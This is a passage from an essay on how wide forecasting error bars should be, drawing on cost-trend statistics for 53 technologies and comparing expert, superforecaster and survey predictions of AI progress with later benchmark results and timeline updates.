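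Stages won't cover every surprise, so somebody still has to decide the doubtful cases. Muehlhauser describes a method that doesn't require anticipating them all: name the judges in advance and forecast what they will decide. The forecasting site Metaculus used it for a question about whether certain companies would produce convincing evidence of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. "Convincing" is vague, but two named people would settle the question, and three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. This method takes time and money, and the forecaster has to predict the judges' opinions as well as the event. But with Brooks's forecast on driverless taxis, for example, someone other than Brooks would at least have decided whether Waymo had proved him wrong.

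## How wide should the error bars be?

Brooks gave dates for his events but no probabilities. A forecaster who wants to state a range needs to know how large errors usually are that far ahead, and there is a good estimate for forecasts of cost. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large the errors would have been if the costs of 53 technologies had been forecast by extending past trends. The technologies include transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

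### How errors grow with distance

The costs of many technologies fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, which means that the natural logarithm of the cost falls by a roughly constant amount. Farmer and Lafond call this yearly amount the drift, μ. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. Costs also move for reasons nobody can foresee, such as a shortage of materials, so each year adds a random shock n. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

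y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures their typical size.

In this random walk model, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises a product's cost by 5% this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and assumes that the cost will return to that line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

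To forecast τ years ahead, a forecaster takes the latest value of y and adds τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last values in that period, because the values in between cancel out. One odd year at either end can therefore distort the estimate.

One source of error is the shocks still to come. Each has a variance (an average squared size) of K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, so after τ years they come to τK². The other source is the estimated drift. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and since the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, its contribution to the variance grows with τ². The total is

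average squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend.

Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5, which requires six years of data. The table shows the formula's results for that much data. The typical error, in multiples of K, is the square root of the sum.

| Horizon in years (τ) | Future shocks (τ) | Uncertain drift (τ²/5) | Sum | Typical error | Typical error if shocks are correlated |
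|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10 | 13 |

The typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year. That ratio is for errors in the logarithm, so errors in money grow faster. If K is 0.10, the forecast is typically off by about 12% after one year and by a factor of 2.7 after 20.

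The forecaster doesn't know K either and has to estimate it from the same few changes. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors against this estimate, the average squared error becomes

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

For m = 5 the extra factor is 2, which doubles every sum in the table but leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged.

The last column allows for the fact that one bad year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a parameter θ, which is zero if the shocks are unrelated. The expression τ + τ²/m then becomes

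[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the value they settled on, the sum at 20 years rises from 100 to about 171.

### How well the formula did

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each possible past year, using only the most recent six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but when Farmer and Lafond ignored the correlation between shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half the real ones. When they included it, with θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon.

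Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it gave the best match between predicted and actual errors, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. When they instead averaged the values for individual technologies, they got about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small over the first few years. Still, adjusting a single number would not have produced a match at 20 different horizons if the errors had grown in a quite different way. Longer records also reduced the errors about as much as the theory predicts, up to the 16 yearly changes that they tested in detail.

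I think the choice of technologies is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting from a prototype. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. One of these was nuclear power, which became more expensive. Someone forecasting in the early years of nuclear power could not have known that it would be excluded, so the error bars for a new technology should be wider than the formula gives.

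Poor measurement, on the other hand, is a reason to think the error bars could be narrower. A television set from 1980 is a different product from one made in 1950, so the price of "a television" is a noisy measure of progress. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would have made their forecasts more accurate.

### From an error in cost to an error in date

Most people want to know when a technology will be cheap or good enough, so they need an error bar in years. The simplest way to get one is to divide the error in the logarithm by the yearly drift. If the logarithm of the cost is 0.5 higher than forecast and falls by 0.10 a year, the technology is five years behind the forecast.

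Farmer and Lafond's data allow a rough general answer. They found that technologies which improve faster also have larger shocks, and fitted a line through the 53 cases:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in the logarithm of cost)

For a technology with a drift of −0.10, this gives a K of almost exactly 0.10. Because K and the drift are about equal in size, the typical errors in the table are also errors in years: about three years for a five-year forecast, five and a half for a ten-year forecast and ten for a 20-year forecast. With correlated shocks, the 20-year forecast's typical error rises to 13 years.

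A faster trend narrows the error bars only a little. If the drift is −0.50, about the rate for transistors, the line gives a K of 0.40, and the typical error of a 20-year forecast falls from ten years to eight. Faster progress makes up for a given shock sooner, but the shocks are also larger.

The error in this model, as a share of the forecast horizon, shrinks slightly as the horizon lengthens, whereas the success rate of the forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded fell sharply. Many of those forecasts were probably about events that had no measured trend behind them and might never happen.

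The conversion also makes the error bar look symmetrical when it shouldn't be. Suppose a product will sell widely once its cost has fallen by 63%, a drop of 1 in the logarithm. At a drift of −0.10 a year, this takes ten years. If the true drift is −0.15, it takes just under seven years, and if it is −0.05, it takes 20. An error of 0.05 in the drift can therefore make the forecast about three years too late or ten years too early. An error bar on a date should extend further on the late side, and it may have no upper limit.

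Solar panel prices are one of the best-documented trends in technology, yet forecasts of them still have wide error bars. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Farmer and Lafond's method, applied to 33 yearly price changes, gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030 and a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18. They put the chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

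### Why a prototype is the hardest case

When OpenAI described GPT-3, anyone comparing it with GPT-2 had only one change to measure. The formula can't produce an error bar from a single change, because estimating how much changes vary takes at least two. The next table shows how the range for a ten-year forecast depends on the length of the record, if the shocks are unrelated and the forecaster has no other information.

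| Yearly changes on record (m) | 90% range, in multiples of the estimated K |
|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | ±49 |
| 3 | ±19 |
| 5 | ±12 |
| 16 | ±7 |
| 33 | ±6 |

With two changes and an estimated K of 0.10, the range runs from less than a hundredth of the central forecast to more than a hundred times it. The range is this wide because two or three changes may be nearly equal by luck, which makes a technology look much steadier than it is. At m = 3, this makes the average squared error infinite, although a 90% range still exists.

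A forecaster can narrow the range by estimating K from the history of other technologies. With that estimate, a single change in the new technology gives a ten-year range of about ±17K, which is narrower than the range from two changes without it. It is still about three times as wide as the range from a long record, and it depends on the new technology behaving like the ones people kept data on.

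Besides having only a short record, the forecaster may have measured the wrong thing. The scaling curve allowed quite narrow error bars for GPT-3's loss, but forecasters had no similar record of how many people would use such a model every week or how long it could work without a mistake.

The forecaster may also have the wrong kind of curve. *The structure of technological learning*, which covers machines that make hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, found that forecasts with the same learning rate could differ materially depending on whether the model included learning between makers of different designs or in different regions. An error bar calculated from one model leaves out the chance that a different model is right.

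Trends also break. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several breaks, which add to the errors they measured, so their formula allows for breaks of average size. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But that conclusion is based on an average over many technologies and may not hold for the one a forecaster cares about. AI's own trend sped up after 2024. A forecaster with a long record can at least see that a new point doesn't fit the trend, which is impossible with only two points.

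The best recent forecasting results are for technologies well past the prototype stage. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studied how 120 technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones. Each followed an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. The paper's central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the truth, even decades ahead, and even when the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use at the time of the forecast.

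That is very good, but nobody can know that a technology is at 5% of its final level until they know what that level will be. All 120 technologies were mature, so the sample leaves out the ones that never spread. Even a central forecast that is usually within a factor of two can need a wide error bar. Wagenvoort and colleagues give a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year for solar power in 2050, so the top of the range is 16 times the bottom.

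### Do experts make their ranges wide enough?

With so little data on a new technology, people usually ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) examined how this works for energy in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared the ranges experts had given for the 2019 costs of six technologies with ranges from statistical models that started from various past years. Some of the models extended the cost trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond did, and others related cost to how much of the technology had been installed.

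Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about nine in ten should have contained the actual cost. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. In a separate comparison of 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, Meng and colleagues found that the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This suggests the experts missed partly because they were overconfident, although their central forecasts were also mostly further off.

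These results support only a cautious conclusion. The longest forecasts looked only ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges included the right answer. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the senior researcher, Laura Diaz Anadon, who points out that the six technologies are related and come from one particular period. The same climate policies made several of them cheaper, so they count as fewer than six independent tests.

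With both methods, the central forecasts of cost were also too high for five of the six technologies. But Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than the trend at horizons of more than 11 years, and they mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Since the errors go both ways, a forecaster should widen the range instead of shifting it in one direction.

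Experts may have a social reason for keeping their ranges narrow. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they say that a cost will drop by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. By Farmer and Lafond's method, the price of solar panels had about a one-in-five chance of falling that much in the ten years after 2013, so an expert who avoided ridicule by leaving it out would have ignored a fairly likely outcome.

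For new technologies, it may be better to ask experts how complex the components are and how much each customer needs them adapted, which experts can judge reliably. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They collected these ratings from experts, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100%. This was not a hard test, because it covered only three technologies with well-known histories, but the method gives a forecaster some idea of the trend before there is any record to measure.

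### "Uncertainty in the exponent"

Some forecasters have the opposite problem, with an error bar so wide that it stops affecting what they do. In 2009 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might plausibly take thousands of years. He said his "uncertainty was in the exponent", which means being unsure whether the answer is closer to ten years, a hundred or a thousand.

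In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson wrote that he had been wrong not to take seriously the possibility that AI would start to change civilisation within a decade or so. In his defence, he said that even with hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. Yudkowsky himself had seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but what worked was making neural networks bigger. He added that once he saw the evidence, during the pandemic, he changed his mind and took a position at OpenAI.

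This is a good defence against the charge that he should have known the date, because hardly anyone did. Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 with Gary Marcus, replied that he had not foreseen the boom when he looked ahead in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, wrote that researchers had thought they understood the theory reasonably well, and that it suggested no method could make such progress in the foreseeable future. Even a carefully calculated range based on that theory would have excluded the progress that followed.

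Aaronson thought his mistake was to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted a dramatic change, and not also on those who predicted none. He didn't blame the width of his range. He had said that he didn't know, and then carried on as if the answer were "not soon." In an earlier post, *The Singularity Is Far*, he had argued that superintelligent AI within a century was possible but less likely than people commonly supposed. In 2023 he concluded that people who don't know what will happen shouldn't assume by default that the world will hardly change.

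Aaronson gave no limits for his range, but an assumed one shows how much an honest "I don't know" implies. Suppose that someone in 2009 thought human-level AI would take between 5 and 5,000 years and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold step then gets the same share: a third for 5 to 50 years, a third for 50 to 500 and a third for 500 to 5,000. The chance that it arrives within the first 15 years, by 2024, is

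log(15/5) / log(5,000/5) = 0.477 / 3 ≈ 16%

That is about one chance in six, from a person who would sincerely say that it might take thousands of years. The chance is easy to overlook because the same range has a median of 158 years and an average of over 700. If the person had spread the probability evenly over calendar years, the chance for the first 15 years would have been only 0.2%. But that would require being almost certain that AI is more than a century away, and someone who is uncertain about the exponent doesn't have that confidence.

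The 16% depends on the limits, and not equally on both.

| Assumed range | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 years | 32% |
| 5 to 500 years | 24% |
| 5 to 5,000 years | 16% |
| 5 to 50,000 years | 12% |
| 10 to 5,000 years | 7% |
| 15 to 5,000 years | 0% |

Making the upper limit ten times as large lowers the chance of AI within 15 years only from 16% to 12%, while raising the lower limit from five years to ten more than halves it. The earliest date people can't rule out therefore matters more than the far end of the range, where they feel most ignorant. Someone in 2009 who wanted to dismiss the possibility of AI in the next 15 years needed a positive reason to think it could not come that soon, beyond the fact that nobody knew when it would come.

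The even spread is an assumption too. A forecaster might reasonably give 20% to the possibility that human-level AI never arrives, which would lower the 16% to 13%. The calculation is more useful as a check on whether people's plans match their stated beliefs than as a forecast, and its result doesn't measure when AI was likely to come. The events of 2023 didn't confirm the figure, since Aaronson was writing about a rapid change under way, not the arrival of human-level AI.

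The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to AI earlier in 2026, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He gives an 80% range of 3 to 100 years for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, much closer to the early end. His main argument for such a wide range is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume most of them are wrong. This is sensible, but the range could still be wrong if all the experts share a mistake, like the one energy experts made about falling costs.

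A range of 3 to 100 years is very hard to prove wrong, and a government minister could take it as permission to choose whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20% too. That is high enough to justify preparing now, but leaves a good chance that a project which takes five years to produce results, such as writing a book, will finish in time to matter.

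## How have experts' dated forecasts of AI held up since 2022?

A range of 3 to 100 years will take a long time to test, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI can already be checked. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters for predicting scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. For MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was about 13%, and the best model scored 50%. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of whether image recognition can withstand deliberate tampering.

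### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, ran a larger exercise with 169 people, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that were settled within a year or so. Participants answered 172 questions, on subjects from the price of hydrogen to the risk of human extinction by 2100, and tried to change each other's minds.

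By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
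| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results were unlikely by the forecasters' estimates, which is stronger evidence of error than a single result with a probability of 2.3%. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvement in language models lies behind all four, so it is fairer to count them as one large miss. Four results together can't be more likely than the least likely of them, so the chance of this outcome was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' estimates and at most 8.6% by the experts'.

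The experts did better here, but that doesn't show they were better forecasters. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so even the superforecasters' estimate was 32 times too high.

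The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

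Individual participants, however, failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions, though it would have been a terrible rule for the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change," but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

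The organisers had also hoped that people's accuracy about 2024 would help show whose views about the distant future, such as how worried to be about AI in 2100, deserved more trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. With only 38 settled questions, each person's score includes a lot of luck, which could hide a weak connection, though a strong one would probably have shown up.

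More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### A panel that forecasts every month

The institute started another project in June 2025, which is easier to follow because its panel answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from universities, industry and policy, and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. Three of the panel's forecasts about what AI can do can already be compared with results.

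| Measure | Median expert's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Task horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

FrontierMath contains problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might need several days to solve. The median member of the public expected AI to score only 50% on it by 2030. Among experts, 23% gave a central forecast of at least 90% by 2030, but AI reached 90% four years before that date.

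The second test consists of hard programming problems. The panel answered between November 20 and December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon afterwards reached the score that the median expert expected for 2030. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was too low by about three problems, and the miss looks large partly because the test is so small.

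The third measure is the task horizon used by METR, a research group that tests AI models. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the panel's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

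The panel also forecast when the horizon at 80% success would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These dates look late. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's horizons at 50% success are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it will take about five months to go from three hours to eight. At half that rate, it would take less than a year.

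Such long-range forecasts can make experts seem more prone to underestimating progress than they are, because underestimates can be identified before overestimates. If experts forecast a score of 75% for 2030, a higher score in 2026 would show that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament don't have this problem, because their dates have passed and any overestimates would also be visible by now.

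### Todd's scores and his two explanations

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compares many of these forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He counts himself among those who underestimated it. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% a year before that. He had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but he puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. His forecast of a six-hour task horizon for the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours, looked on track in October. Of his five formal forecasts, three landed inside his ranges and two were much too slow.

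Todd gives two explanations for why his forecasts were too slow. The first is that AI progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to the older, slower trend, so he often chose a number about halfway between the two.

If the slower trend doubles a model's task horizon every eight months and the faster one every four, the horizon grows eightfold over two years on the slower trend and 64-fold on the faster one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling every six months gets a 16-fold increase, a quarter of the faster trend's. Choosing a rate between the two was reasonable when both trends were believable, but the resulting central forecast matched neither, and an error bar that reflected the uncertainty had to include both.

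Todd's second explanation is that he misread the early part of a curve. He now thinks that the same amount of progress that raises a model's score from 2% to 4% also raises it from 10% to 20%. It is natural to see the first rise as a gain of two points and expect 10% to become 12%. From 2%, four gains of two points lead to 10%, while four doublings lead to 32%.

Scores can't keep doubling, since they stop at 100%. A forecaster can instead assume that the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, double at each step. Starting from 2%, the score then rises to roughly 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72% and 84%, climbing fastest in the middle and slowing near the top.

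FrontierMath fits this fairly well. The best score was 2% when the benchmark appeared in late 2024, about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The second rise was larger in percentage points and took less time. In odds, the first rise was about five doublings in a little over a year and the second about four and a half in nine months, so progress was only slightly faster. Someone who extended the 2025 trend in odds at the end of that year would have forecast roughly 90% for September. But it is easy to find the right curve for one benchmark afterwards, and forecasters in mid-2025 had seen less of it.

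### What 2,778 researchers expected

Other surveys cover much later dates. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

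A year earlier, the date for an even chance had been 2060. Almost all the questions were the same in both rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording can't explain the 13-year shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds probably explains much of it.

Wording does explain a lot of the variation within a single round. The survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median was 2116, 69 years later than for every *task*. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to the occupation question requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so a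 machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. At least one of the medians must therefore be a poor guide to what researchers believe, and nobody knows which.

Sarma and colleagues note that how a question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts gives some people a year and asks for a probability, and gives others a probability and asks for a year. The first group's answers tend to imply later dates.

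The published dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. If someone's highest probability is 30% after 50 years, the year they would reach 50% depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. A median of 2116 must depend heavily on such extrapolation.

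### When would AI solve a famous problem?

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids. Nobody has formally validated the solution yet, and that could take several years, but by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

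If the solution stands, the median forecast was 28 years too late. The researchers expected to wait almost 30 years and waited 21 months, so they were wrong by a factor of about 17. By either measure, this error is much bigger than the error so far in the one-to-three-year forecast of AGI, although people mock forecasts more when they are too early than when they are too late.

The panel did only a little better in 2025. Its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, but only 10% by 2027. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter above 81% and another quarter below 30%. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. He had reasonably thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making original discoveries, but the gap turned out to be months rather than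 decades.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy."

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's second scenario, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many figures for the months before, which let its authors check the forecast against events.

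In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each predicted quantity had changed with its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. At that rate, something that happens 13 months into the scenario takes 20 months in reality. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August to a range of 70 to 90%.

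These percentages depend heavily on what the grader counts. The 65% is based on averages for each category of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse measure. Progress on the task horizon was at 66% of the pace in their published graph and 104% of the pace in their model. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%.

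The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events. A project has more ways to run late than early, so the most likely date usually comes before the median, the date with even odds. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and later in 2025 he moved it to about 2030. In 2026 the authors brought their dates forward. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives their medians for an "Automated Coder," an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The table also includes the figures from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

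| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasters gave 80% ranges as well as medians. In August, Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030 and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, with a range from January 2027 to January 2050. Every median in the table falls within that forecaster's August range, so the changes over those months were smaller than the stated uncertainty.

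*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, forecasts a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher." A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

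For Kokotajlo and Halstead, the new date was inside the old range. Both men's ranges for the easier milestone, an AI that can replace programmers, began in January 2027, and an AI that can replace the best researchers can presumably replace programmers too. Lifland's new view was near the edge of his old range, even though that range was 43 years long. In August he had given only a 10% chance that even the easier milestone would come by June 2027, but three months later he thought the harder one would probably come by December 2027.

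The error bars did worse on the evidence that caused the change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So although their ranges for the dates were wide enough, the model's range for the process that determines those dates was much too narrow. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and the bottom of that range would be far less improbable under the model.

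Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, although critics sometimes treat every change as an admission of failure. Changes that always went in the same direction would be more worrying, because the forecaster could have predicted the next one and made it already. Kokotajlo's median moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Other forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier too. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

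The expert panel expects AGI much later than these dates. In spring 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Even allowing for their different definitions, the panel's forecast and *AI 2027* can't both be well-informed forecasts of the next two years.

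### Are forecasters too slow?

Most of the forecasts that have been wrong so far expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and Todd's claim that nearly everyone underestimated AI is mostly right for mathematics and programming. But some people who followed AI closely made much better short-term forecasts, and others expected faster progress than occurred.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, the best benchmark scores at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

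| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Three of these medians were close, counting SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was a little too high. About a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges, and roughly 80% of those ranges contained the result across the five benchmarks. That is almost perfect calibration on average, but the share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and five results from one year are a small sample.

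The survey doesn't support the idea that these people did well because they expected fast progress in general. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so here too people's short-run accuracy had little to do with their views on the longer run.

Another group, of 15 forecasters on Metaculus, overestimated progress on FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 was 66%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 52% to 78%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). The actual score was below that range. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release, and many people extrapolated too much from that jump. Epoch AI found a smaller overestimate in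 its own survey, where the median forecast was much too low before o3 and about 10% too high after it. Forecasts of the same benchmark were therefore too low, almost exactly right or too high, depending on who made them and what they had just seen.

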